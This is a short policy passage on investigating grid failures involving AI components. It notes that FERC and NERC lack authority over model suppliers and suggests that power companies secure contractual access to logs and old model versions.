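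For infrastructure, a separate board might duplicate existing work. FERC and NERC would investigate a blackout whether or not an AI component had contributed to it, and they understand grids better than an AI specialist would. But they lack authority over the company that supplied the model, because NERC's standards bind grid owners and operators rather than their software suppliers. AI investigators with the power to compel evidence could assist them without taking over the inquiry. In the meantime, power companies can write access to logs and old model versions into their supplier contracts before anything fails.
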